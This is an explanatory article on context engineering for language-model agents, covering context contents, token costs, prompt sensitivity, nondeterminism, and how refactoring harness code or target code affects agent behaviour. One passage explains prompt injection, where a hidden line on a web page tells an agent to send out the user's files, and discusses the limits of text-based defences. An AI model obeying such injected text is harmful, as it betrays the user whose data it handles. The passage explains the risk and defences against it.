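# Context engineering for language-model agents: how prompts and memory shape behaviour at runtime, and how this differs from code organisation

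## What does an agent's context contain, and what is context engineering?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or researching a question on the web. The model on its own only turns text into more text. On each call, it can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives, which is its context. Context engineering means deciding what goes into that context.

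Engineers measure context in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of one. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in one call. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for most of its recent Claude models, enough for several long novels, but agents still run into the limit.

### The loop

The harness is an ordinary program around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and repeats the loop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, are harnesses in this sense, each with a model inside. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a program a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its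 instructions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs the cycle. The harness sends the model a context. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments (for example, to list the files in a folder). The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the text it sent before, and sends all of it again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

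The full context has to go back to the model with every call because the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with every request. The developer can also make up the model's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them. An agent's only record of what it did two minutes ago is therefore the one the harness supplies, which may be inaccurate. A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a few minutes so that the harness sends only the new messages, but the model still depends on that record.

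### What the context contains

Very little of an agent's context is the user's request. The blogger 0xkato, in *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, pointed Codex at a local server that saved each request and returned a canned answer. The 16-character prompt "Reply with pong." produced a request of roughly 9,435 tokens, of which the prompt and its wrapping made up about 25.

Most of the remainder was instructions and tool descriptions. Codex's main instructions took about 3,700 tokens. They form the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness's maker writes and that open the context on every call. Tool descriptions took about 3,900 tokens. The harness's maker writes these for the built-in tools, and outside developers write them for any add-ons the user connects. Because add-ons can bring many descriptions, harnesses have begun to leave them out until they are needed. When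 0xkato connected a server with three extra tools, their names and descriptions were absent from the first request and entered the context only after a lookup.

Users write the next part of the context, which is a file in the code repository such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This context file describes the project for the agent, including how to build it, which conventions to follow and which package manager the team uses. The harness loads it at the start of a session. The same agent can work under different instructions in the same repository, depending on the folder where the user starts it. Codex, for example, gathers every AGENTS.md from the top of the repository down to the starting folder. In 0xkato's test, it did not pick up a file one level further down, even after the agent had listed that folder's contents.

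A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads only when a task calls for it. Vendors and users both write them. At first the context holds only the skill's name, a short description and its location. In 0xkato's recordings, a skill with a 200-word body took up about 125 tokens before it was opened. Skills move the choice of what to load from the harness to the model. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, records who decides to load the text for most of the features it covers. The harness loads some text at fixed points, a person loads some by typing a command, and the model loads the rest when its output calls for it. An agent can run unsupervised only if the model can load text this way, but a skill may then not load when its author expects it to.

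An agent's context also contains retrieved text, such as source files, search results and web pages, which usually wasn't written for the agent. In an older design that is still common, a program searches a collection of documents before calling the model and adds the best matches to the context. Coding agents mostly keep file paths and links in their context instead, and fetch the contents with a tool when they need them. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this approach "just in time". 0xkato found that a file's contents reached the model only after the agent had read the file, and then stayed in every later request. This included files that the repository's settings told other tools to ignore, and a mock file of the kind programmers use to store passwords.

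History is the running record of the messages, tool calls and results that the model and its tools produce during a session. It grows with every round, sometimes abruptly. After a command printed 10,000 lines, one of 0xkato's requests grew from about 9,600 tokens to about 25,800, even though Codex had kept only the beginning and end of the output. When the history gets too long, the harness can replace it with a summary and continue from that, which engineers call compaction.

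Memory is text saved outside the context window and loaded back into it later, often in another session. In Claude Code, the agent keeps a file of notes for itself, such as build commands that worked and mistakes to avoid. Each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, so notes the model wrote in earlier sessions become part of its instructions.

### A bug fix in three calls

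Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a session in which a user asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. Before the user types anything, the context holds 7,850 tokens: 4,200 of system prompt, 1,800 of project instructions, 680 of memory, 450 of skill descriptions, 320 of the user's personal preferences, 280 about the computer and the repository, and 120 of names of add-on tools. The user's request adds 45. The session would run like this if it were cut down to three calls.

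| Call | New in the context | Tokens added | Context sent | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up text (7,850) and the user's request (45) | 7,895 | 7,895 | Tool call: read the login file |
| 2 | The file's contents (2,400) and a rule for files in that folder (380) | 2,780 | 10,675 | Tool call: edit the file |
| 3 | The edit (400) and a report from an automatic formatter (120) | 520 | 11,195 | Final message: the bug is fixed |

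Someone on the team had written the 380-token rule earlier and tied it to that folder. When the agent opened a file there, the harness inserted the rule into the second call without the user or the model asking for it.

Cost depends on the fourth column. The context ends at about 11,200 tokens, but the harness has sent 29,765 in all, because each call resends the content of earlier calls. The gap grows in longer sessions. 0xkato recorded a different bug fix over ten requests, in which the context grew from about 9,800 tokens to 11,900, while the requests totalled about 108,600. The replies in that trace were scripted in advance, and a real session would carry more tokens per round. Providers reduce the cost with prefix caching, which reuses the computation for an unchanged opening section of the context, making those tokens cheaper and faster to process.

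### From prompts to contexts

When most applications called a model only once, to classify a message or draft a paragraph, developers naturally focused on the wording of the instructions, and this was called prompt engineering. The term "context engineering" spread in June 2025. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, posted that he preferred it because it better described the skill of giving a model everything it would need for a task to be solvable. Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, agreed and described the skill as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted both posts that month. He thought the new name would last because most people had come to see "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing things into a chatbot.

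Karpathy says "just the right" because a model with too little context lacks what it needs, while too much context, or too much that is irrelevant, may raise costs and lower performance. He makes this point in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering*.

A formal definition followed in July. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 1,400 papers, nearly all of which must predate the term's popularity. The survey gathered existing work on retrieval, memory and tool use under a new heading. In its notation, prompt engineering treats the context C as one fixed string, C = prompt. Context engineering treats it as the output of an assembly function:

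C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

The components c are instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The engineer tries to improve the whole set of functions that retrieve, select and assemble these components. The best set gives the highest expected reward over a range of tasks while keeping the context C within the context window. The reward for each task comes from comparing the model's output with an ideal answer.

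This formula states the problem usefully, but it makes the contrast with a hand-written prompt look sharper than it is. In both cases the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The difference is that a person writes a prompt once, while a program assembles the context afresh at every step. The formula also assumes a reward and an ideal answer for each task. Benchmarks have those, but a team working on its own software mostly doesn't. As a consequence, the Thoughtworks memo says, "there are no unit tests for context engineering". It adds that context engineering is not really engineering, despite the name, because the outcome still depends on how the model interprets what it receives. The memo instead defines it in a colleague's plainer words, as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result".

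Anthropic's guide, published in September 2025, draws a similar distinction. It defines prompt engineering as writing and organising instructions, and context engineering as choosing and maintaining all the tokens the model receives each time the harness calls it, including those that come from elsewhere. Its central advice is to find the "smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. The guide supports this with an account of how models process text and with studies of context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows, but it reports no trial in which a trimmed context beat a fuller one. The principle is a recommendation from a company with a lot of practical experience, and it is harder to apply than it sounds because nobody can tell in advance which tokens are high-signal. Anthropic partly acknowledges this difficulty. It adds that minimal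 need not mean short, and suggests starting with a minimal prompt on the best available model and adding instructions as failures appear.

The terminology has continued to change. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, place context engineering second in a sequence of four phases, after prompt engineering and before harness engineering, because a well-chosen input does not detect or correct an agent that has gone off course. They say that all four phases coexist. The boundaries are loose, since de Macedo counts context management among the defining features of a harness.

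### Pass rate and footprint

"A better result" can refer to whether an agent's work is correct or to how the agent produced it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) records ten measurements for each run of a coding agent, and only the pass rate measures correctness. In this study, the pass rate is the share of a task's hidden tests that the finished code passes, while other studies use the term for the share of whole tasks that an agent completes. The other nine measurements describe the process, including input and output tokens, rounds of the loop, files opened and files reread after an edit. "Footprint" here means everything an agent consumes on a task, including time.

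Two agents can have the same pass rate but different token footprints. One that opens forty files to fix a bug may cost several times as much as one that opens four. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of around 4 million tokens per task across leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Most of these are input tokens, as expected when an agent's loop keeps resending its own history. Token counts are only a rough guide to the bill because cached tokens cost less. They also vary widely between runs of the same task, so a single run is weak evidence of an agent's footprint.

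The claim at issue is that prompts and memory shape what an agent does at runtime, so changing either can alter its pass rate, its footprint or both. Refactoring, by contrast, changes how code is organised and should not change what the program does.

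## Why can rewriting a prompt change behaviour when reorganising code does not?

Programmers can rename variables, split long functions and move files without changing a program's results because a programming language has fixed rules, called its semantics, for what each piece of code does. A variable's name doesn't affect its value, and a function returns the same number whichever file it is in.

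*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement formally. In this benchmark, coding agents must speed up existing software without changing what it does. If S is the original program and S′ the rewritten one, then S′(x) ≡ S(x) has to hold for every test input x. The comparison covers only what the program's callers can see, such as returned values, error messages and exit codes, which the paper calls the observable contract. Agents may change everything else, even the programming language. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so the benchmark runs both versions on hidden inputs and compares the results. Of 1,080 attempts by six agents, 306 failed. Refactoring therefore often goes wrong in practice, but the program's semantics provide a standard for judging when it has.

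No standard defines how a model must respond to a prompt. A model doesn't violate the rules of any language when it responds differently to two sentences that mean the same thing to everyone who reads them.

### The identical-tokens test

Given a context c, a model assigns a probability p(y | c) to every possible output y. Changing even one token produces a different context c′, and nothing in the model's construction forces p(y | c′) to equal p(y | c). Developers train models on many phrasings of the same request, which pushes the distributions for those phrasings closer together but doesn't guarantee that they match.

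Refactoring a harness cannot change the model's output distribution if the harness still sends the model exactly the same tokens at each step.

The test extends from one call to a whole session. Write cₖ for the context of call k, yₖ for the model's reply and oₖ for what the tools return. The probability of a particular session is then

P(y₁, o₁, y₂, o₂, …) = p(y₁ | c₁) · q(o₁ | y₁) · p(y₂ | c₂) · q(o₂ | y₁, o₁, y₂) · …

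where q describes how the harness, its tools and the outside world respond to a reply. The harness builds each cₖ from the replies and results so far. If the new version builds the same cₖ from every possible history, and runs the tools in the same way, then every factor keeps its value and so does the product.

Suppose a function called build_context returns a coding agent's system prompt, which includes two instructions. The first is to run the full test suite after every change, and the second is to skip the tests when the agent has edited only documentation. A programmer splits build_context into two modules, one to load the instructions and one to join them. The new code returns exactly the same string. The split cannot change the agent's behaviour, because the model never receives the code that builds the prompt.

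The programmer then swaps the two paragraphs, so that the exception comes before the rule. A human reader would understand the instructions the same way, but the model now receives a different sequence of tokens. The programmer has to run the agent to find out whether it will still skip the tests after editing a README file. The swap may well make no difference. The test separates changes that cannot affect the model's output from changes that might, but it does not estimate how large an effect will be.

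A programmer can easily check whether a code change alters what the model receives by recording the requests that the old and new harness send for the same inputs, as 0xkato did with Codex, and comparing the two files with an ordinary text-comparison tool. Keeping the inputs the same takes some care. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, treat the construction of the context as a separate source of variation. A search may return different documents, a memory file may have grown, or a tool may be missing from the list. In such cases the harness has made a different call, even if the user typed the same request. They recommend freezing the retrieved text, the memory and the tool list before comparing anything.

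### How a context alters the computation

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar blocks. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network then processes each vector separately. After the last block, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts those scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

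In the swapped prompt, the vectors for the exception can no longer include information about the general rule, because the rule now comes later. The final vector is therefore computed from different inputs, and the scores will usually shift at least a little. The token the model picks is then added to the context for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a small difference can become a different search query or file edit, so the tools return different text and the sessions diverge further.

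A more exact account comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They showed that adding a passage to the context has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the block's weights, the numbers that training sets. Take a simplified block in which the attention layer's output goes straight into a neural network whose first layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token when the passage is missing, and a⁺ its output when the passage is there. Now define

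ΔW = W(a⁺ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

If the passage is missing but the weights are W + ΔW, the first layer computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a⁺ − a)(aᵀa) / ‖a‖² = Wa⁺

which is exactly what it would have computed with the passage present and the weights unchanged. Everything after that point is the same too. The matrix ΔW has rank 1, meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It changes how the layer treats inputs along the direction of a and leaves inputs at right angles to a alone. Of all the matrices that would do the job, it is the smallest.

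On this view, editing a prompt is more like changing what a program does than reorganising its code. The weights determine what function the block computes, and the context acts as if it had changed them. Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the weights themselves stay the same. The effect lasts only as long as the passage stays in the context.

The formula holds only when a ≠ 0, and this simple form covers a single block without skip connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Dherin and colleagues also give a version for a stack of blocks with skip connections. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, objected that the skip connections in that version do not quite match the architecture of real models. They extended the result to every token position, to later blocks and to layer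 normalisation, a standard rescaling step. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) gives a proof for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, provided that no component of one intermediate vector is zero.

A more serious limit is that ΔW depends on the current token, because the vectors a and a⁺ do, so the model would need a new ΔW for each token it generates. No single change to the weights is exactly equivalent to a prompt. Dherin and colleagues did fit one fixed change that approximated a given context across many queries, but only in a one-block model trained on linear regression. They checked the exact formula in a ten-layer regression model, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour used a five-layer model on the same kind of task, and note that their analysis covers only one step of generation.

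The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because it follows from algebra and applies to any layer that can take in a context, even with untrained weights. So it describes how a prompt can act like a change to the model, but it does not predict the size of the effect. Two paraphrases might produce almost the same ΔW, and only measurements can show how often they don't.

### How much wording, format and order matter

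Researchers began measuring this on question-answering benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues were among those who reported, in 2023, that small changes to a prompt could change scores substantially. In one example, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), who give that example in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the problem lay in the scoring. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or search its reply for an answer in a set format. A right answer in an unexpected form gets no credit. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of each prompt, and scored most answers twice, once in the usual way and once by asking another language model whether the answer matched the correct one. On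 the science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve prompts under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

This is a strong objection to the early numbers. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers, and the people mostly agreed with the model judge. That check matters because *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that model judges give inconsistent verdicts when someone rephrases their instructions.

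In the same human check, models were still sensitive to wording. A model's answers were all right or all wrong across the twelve prompts for only 73% of the sampled questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Average accuracy stayed steady because, when the wording changed, models got about as many questions newly wrong as newly right. A steady average is reassuring for someone comparing models on a benchmark, but less so for someone whose agent has one particular job to do.

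The best measurement so far does not show that coding agents are more sensitive to rewording than question-answering models, though in principle they could be, because a misreading can "propagate through subsequent actions" (*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, 2026). *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite bug reports and feature requests from two standard benchmarks in the casual style of real users, keeping error messages, code and file paths unchanged. Four models attempted 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests, three times each. Depending on the model, rewording changed the share of bugs fixed by between −1.6 and +0.9 percentage points, and the share of feature requests completed by between −3.9 and +0.7. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

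Removing information mattered far more than changing the tone. When Kim and colleagues cut the sentences that described how the software should behave, the share of bugs fixed fell by an average of 8 percentage points, and the drop was significant for all four models. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. Kim and colleagues changed only the user's request, not the harness's own instructions, and they didn't test the strongest models of the time. Even so, their results are good evidence that a capable coding agent with a clear task can cope with a change of tone.

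When the task is vague, however, rewording the prompt can change behaviour substantially. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave small models a set of files and an open-ended prompt, and tried rewordings such as "It is entirely up to you what you do." In one scenario, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded that it needed an instruction in six of ten runs with the original prompt, in none of ten with one rewording and in all ten with another. These samples are small, but the difference between the two rewordings is hard to attribute to chance.

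Order can have even larger effects. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested agents that had to choose from a list of accounts. Across six combinations of model and domain, reversing the list without changing the records lowered the share of runs in which agents chose their usual default by 63 to 98 percentage points. In one combination, the share fell from 97% to zero.

A tool's position in a list can also affect whether a model picks it. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered five models two tools that could both place an order. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.) When the tools differed only in their names or the names of their servers, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) also found a large effect of position in every model it tested, although some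 models favoured the second tool instead. The effect was greatest when the descriptions gave the agent no other basis for choosing.

The order in which tools are listed may hardly matter when one tool is clearly right. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shuffled a list of 15 tools five ways, and instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters still chose correctly almost every time.

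These results are fairly consistent if sensitivity to a prompt change depends on how much the rest of the context determines the agent's choice. Tone has little effect when a bug report states the goal, whereas position is all that distinguishes two interchangeable tools. This is an interpretation, since no study here directly varied that factor across tasks, but it would explain why some researchers find prompts fragile and others find them robust. It also suggests that stating a preference explicitly would help. In *The Default Trap*, agents followed an explicit priority in either order.

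### Telling an effect from chance

An agent can behave differently on two runs with the same prompt, so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it shows very little about the edit's effect. Most of this variation comes from sampling. The model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and the temperature setting controls how strongly it favours more likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which should make its output repeatable.

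The same prompt can produce different outputs even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects how the chip divides up its sums. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change a token's score, which is enough to change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

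Engineers can remove this effect by using the same order of addition for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output in 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model this way, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the drop to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, support the method. In its test, a single request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch by 56%.

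For agents, the resulting noise is large compared with the effects that people try to measure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Although nothing changed between the ten runs, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

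Switching off sampling can also distort the result. One of the three models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, in the same harness. A researcher who set the temperature to 0 to get a cleaner comparison would have tested a considerably weaker agent.

The remedy is more runs, often many more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36. The paper's own experiment ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Identical runs typically varied by slightly more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker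 pairing 28% to 44% of the time. The experiment compared agents and models, but the same statistics apply when comparing two versions of a prompt on one task.

With three runs per condition, Kim and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect of one or two points, so their null result looks less conclusive. The effect of reversing the account list is not in doubt, because a drop of 63 points or more is far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

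Noise also makes the identical-tokens test more useful. If a team refactors its harness and then sees its score fall by 3 points on a single benchmark run, it cannot tell from the score whether it has broken something. If the recorded requests before and after the refactor are identical for the same histories, the team can rule out the prompt as the cause without running the benchmark again.

### No scope for instructions, no barrier around data

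Programming languages limit which parts of a program a piece of code can affect. A variable defined inside one function is normally inaccessible to the others, and when two definitions conflict, the language specifies which one applies. These rules, called scope, are a large part of why programmers can change one function without rereading the rest.

Instructions in a prompt have no scope. Any earlier token can influence any later one through the attention layers, so a paragraph about one subject may affect the agent's behaviour on another. The harness can control when an instruction enters the context, as Claude Code does with rules tied to a folder. But the rule then stays in later requests, even after the agent moves to other folders, and only the model's interpretation limits it to the files its author intended.

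*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which two instructions conflicted. An agent was timing out on four test cases because it kept trying to use file tools it didn't have. An automatic optimiser added an instruction not to call those tools when they were unavailable, and two of the four cases then passed. But that section of the prompt already opened with an emphatic order to read a reference file first, and the new instruction came below it. The optimiser moved its instruction to the top and added a statement that it overrode everything else, and all four cases passed.

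The paper attributes the result to the new position and the explicit claim to priority. That is plausible, but the second version also told the agent not to retry, and four cases are too few to show which change was responsible. The episode does illustrate how people resolve such conflicts in a prompt. The optimiser had to try one arrangement after another, whereas in a program people could have looked up which rule took precedence.

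The context also has no firm barrier between instructions and data. An agent that summarises a web page receives the page as tokens in the same sequence as its instructions. If someone has hidden a sentence on the page telling the agent to send them the user's files, the agent may do so. This is called prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes a visitor's text to a database and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a language model has only one input for both.

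Harnesses mark which parts of the context come from the developer, the user and the tools, and developers train models to give the developer's text more weight. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the marks are themselves tokens, and only training makes the model follow them. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists the usual text-based defences: labelling the source of each passage, putting delimiters around it and instructing the model to treat retrieved text as information only. Bousetouane warns that these defences are not a complete security boundary, because the model processes trusted and untrusted tokens by the same mechanism.

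The stronger defences are outside the model. A developer can give the agent only the tools it needs, run it in a sandbox without access to sensitive files, check its output and require a person to confirm risky actions. De Macedo expects every harness to have controls of this kind, which work even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. They limit the damage but do not stop the injected text from influencing the model. An agent with memory is exposed for longer because text an attacker plants in one session may come back in another.

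### Where refactoring reaches the model

The contrast between code and prompts holds only when the two are separate, and in an agent they often aren't. Some agent frameworks, including LangChain, generate tool descriptions by default from a function's name, parameters and docstring (the programmer's note on what the function does). Suppose a programmer renames get_order to fetch_purchase_record and updates every line that calls it. The program's tests pass, and the refactoring is correct by the usual standard, but it has also changed the prompt because the model's list of tools now contains a different name.

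Renaming a tool may do little harm. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, differences in tool names had almost no visible influence when there were two tools, because their position in the list dominated. Other routine code changes look riskier. If the framework lists tools in the order the code defines them, sorting the functions alphabetically reorders the list, which could reverse the agent's choice between near-identical tools. In the same experiment, a GPT model picked the tool that listed its parameters separately at the top level in 97% of trials, almost regardless of the tool's position. A programmer who groups five parameters into a single object could therefore steer the agent towards another tool.

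Under Wang and colleagues' idea of an observable contract, a refactoring preserves what a program's callers can see. In an agent, one of those callers is a language model that reads names, comments and error messages as text, so the contract for code that feeds the context has to include that text. A team can then treat renaming a tool like any other change to a public interface and test it before release.

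Refactoring can also change how fast a program runs while its results stay the same. In *FrontierRefactor*, 208 of the 1,080 submissions (19.3%) returned the right results but ran slower than the original on at least one workload. One agent replaced a simple lookup in a TypeScript program with nested queries and cut its speed by more than half. Another made a C++ image-reading program about thirty times slower. These agents were trying to make the code faster, and half the tasks involved translating it into another language, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary tidying slows a program down. Some of the 208 may also be measurement error, because the benchmark counted any speed below the original as a slowdown but counted a speedup only if it exceeded the noise.

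A harness's speed usually affects only the time part of the footprint. But if a tool becomes slow enough to hit a time limit, the harness puts an error message into the model's context instead of the result. The identical-tokens test would detect this only if the recorded sessions included a slow run.

A coding agent reads the code it works on, so refactoring that code changes the text in the agent's context even when the code's behaviour stays the same. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that agents resolved fewer issues in 13 of 16 combinations of harness, model and benchmark after the benchmark code was rewritten without changing what it did.

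## Does it matter how the code an agent works on is organised?

Unlike the harness's own code, the code an agent works on reaches the model as text, including variable names and comments that don't affect how the program runs. Refactoring this code therefore changes the context as soon as the agent opens an altered file. The first context c₁ usually stays the same, but the tool that reads the file returns a different result o₁, which then goes into the next context.

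### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Trivedi and Schmitt ran the most direct test of how much this matters. They needed pairs of repositories that behaved identically and differed only in cleanliness, which don't occur naturally, so they had coding agents build six. Three of the original repositories were clean, and agents degraded them by merging small functions into the code that called them, copying logic and adding code that never runs. The other three were already messy, and agents removed duplication and dead code and split up some of the largest functions. The agents reran the test suites while making these changes to check that behaviour stayed the same.

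"Clean" here means having few violations of the rules in SonarQube, a program that inspects code for likely problems without running it. In one pair, SonarQube found 94 violations in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one.

The study used 33 tasks. Each task description specified the software's intended behaviour without naming any files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, attempted each task ten times on each version, for 660 runs in all.

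The agent's pass rate was almost the same on the cleaner code (0.913) as on the messier code (0.921). On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also went back to files it had already edited 34% less often, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as less uncertainty about its earlier edits.

These averages combine tasks that behaved quite differently. The table gives the change on the cleaner version relative to the messier one.

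| Type of task | Tasks | Pass rate | Input tokens | Files read | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% |
| Centred on one complex method or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% |
| Control | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% |

The control tasks involved simple work in places where the two versions were identical. Their 75% drop in returns comes from three rereads on a single task. Their 3.8% rise in input tokens is more informative, because it shows how much token use in a small group of tasks can change by chance when code cleanliness isn't a factor.

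Two cases help explain why tasks centred on a complex method saved no tokens. BCEL is a library for analysing compiled Java programs, and one task was to add a note to its printed output. In the messy version, the relevant logic was in two functions, each several hundred lines long. The cleanup turned each into a short function that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens and 32% fewer turns, although the files were no shorter overall.

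In the other case, the agent had to limit how many jobs could run at once in Genie, a system for launching computing jobs. The cleanup had added helpers around the main launch function but left that function unchanged. The agent had more places to look and nothing was easier to find, so it used 8% more input tokens on the clean version. Splitting up code seems to help an agent when it makes the relevant code easier to find by searching.

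Token use also varied widely between runs of the same task on the same version. In each set of ten runs, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. On one task the range was 1.4 million to 10.6 million. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped 9.7% of runs as outliers before averaging. Excluding the controls, the cleaner version used fewer input tokens on 16 of 27 tasks and more on the other 11. A fair coin tossed 27 times would give at least 16 heads about 22% of the time, so the token saving is far from certain. The evidence that agents returned less often to files they had edited is more convincing, because the drop appeared in all six repositories.

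Comments were another possible explanation for the savings on clean code. In one repository, the clean version had about 8,200 more lines of them, which might have guided the agent or added to its reading. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs and ran the tasks again, five times per version. In that repository, the agent went from using 1.2% more input tokens on the clean version than on the messy one to using 18.0% fewer. Shorter files accounted for part of the change, but a 13.0% saving remained after adjusting for length. In the two pairs whose comments already matched, the gap barely changed. Extra comments therefore don't explain the savings on clean code, and in this repository they may have hidden a saving.

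Both authors work for SonarSource, the company that makes the code-quality tool SonarQube. They chose the repositories, built both versions and produced the tasks, and they acknowledge that any bias in those choices would carry through to the results. SonarSource would presumably have preferred to find that clean code raises the pass rate, which makes the null result on correctness more credible. But that result covers only one model in one harness, and the tests checked only the requested change, so an agent could have broken something else without lowering its score.

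### Names

SonarQube's rules do not detect uninformative names, which strongly affect how language models rate the readability of code. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, replaced the variable and method names in 12 Java classes with the names of vegetables and spices. SonarQube's results did not change. Nine language models rated the readability of each class from 0 to 100, and most of their scores fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score for every class, by 20% to 78%. Removing the comments left most scores unchanged, as did fixing the problems SonarQube had flagged.

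*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the names in code affect what a model can do with it. Models summarised realistic Python classes, first with the original names and then with meaningless ones. GPT-4o's score for whole-class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper when it had the original names, but described the updates to a grid line by line when it didn't. Scores fell much less for solutions to programming contests, probably because their variable names are usually only a letter or two long already.

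A summary of a program's purpose depends on names because programmers put much of the information about purpose in them. But Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which names cannot affect, and replacing the names still lowered accuracy in most cases. On 37 complex classes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.2% when placeholders such as "var1" replaced the names. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.5% with placeholders, and to 69.3% with strings that looked nearly identical to one another.

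Memorisation explains some of this. When the researchers gave contest programs new inputs, GPT-4o sometimes replied with the published output for the old input. It did so 13 times with the original names, five times with the near-identical strings and twice with misleading names. A familiar name can apparently prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working it out.

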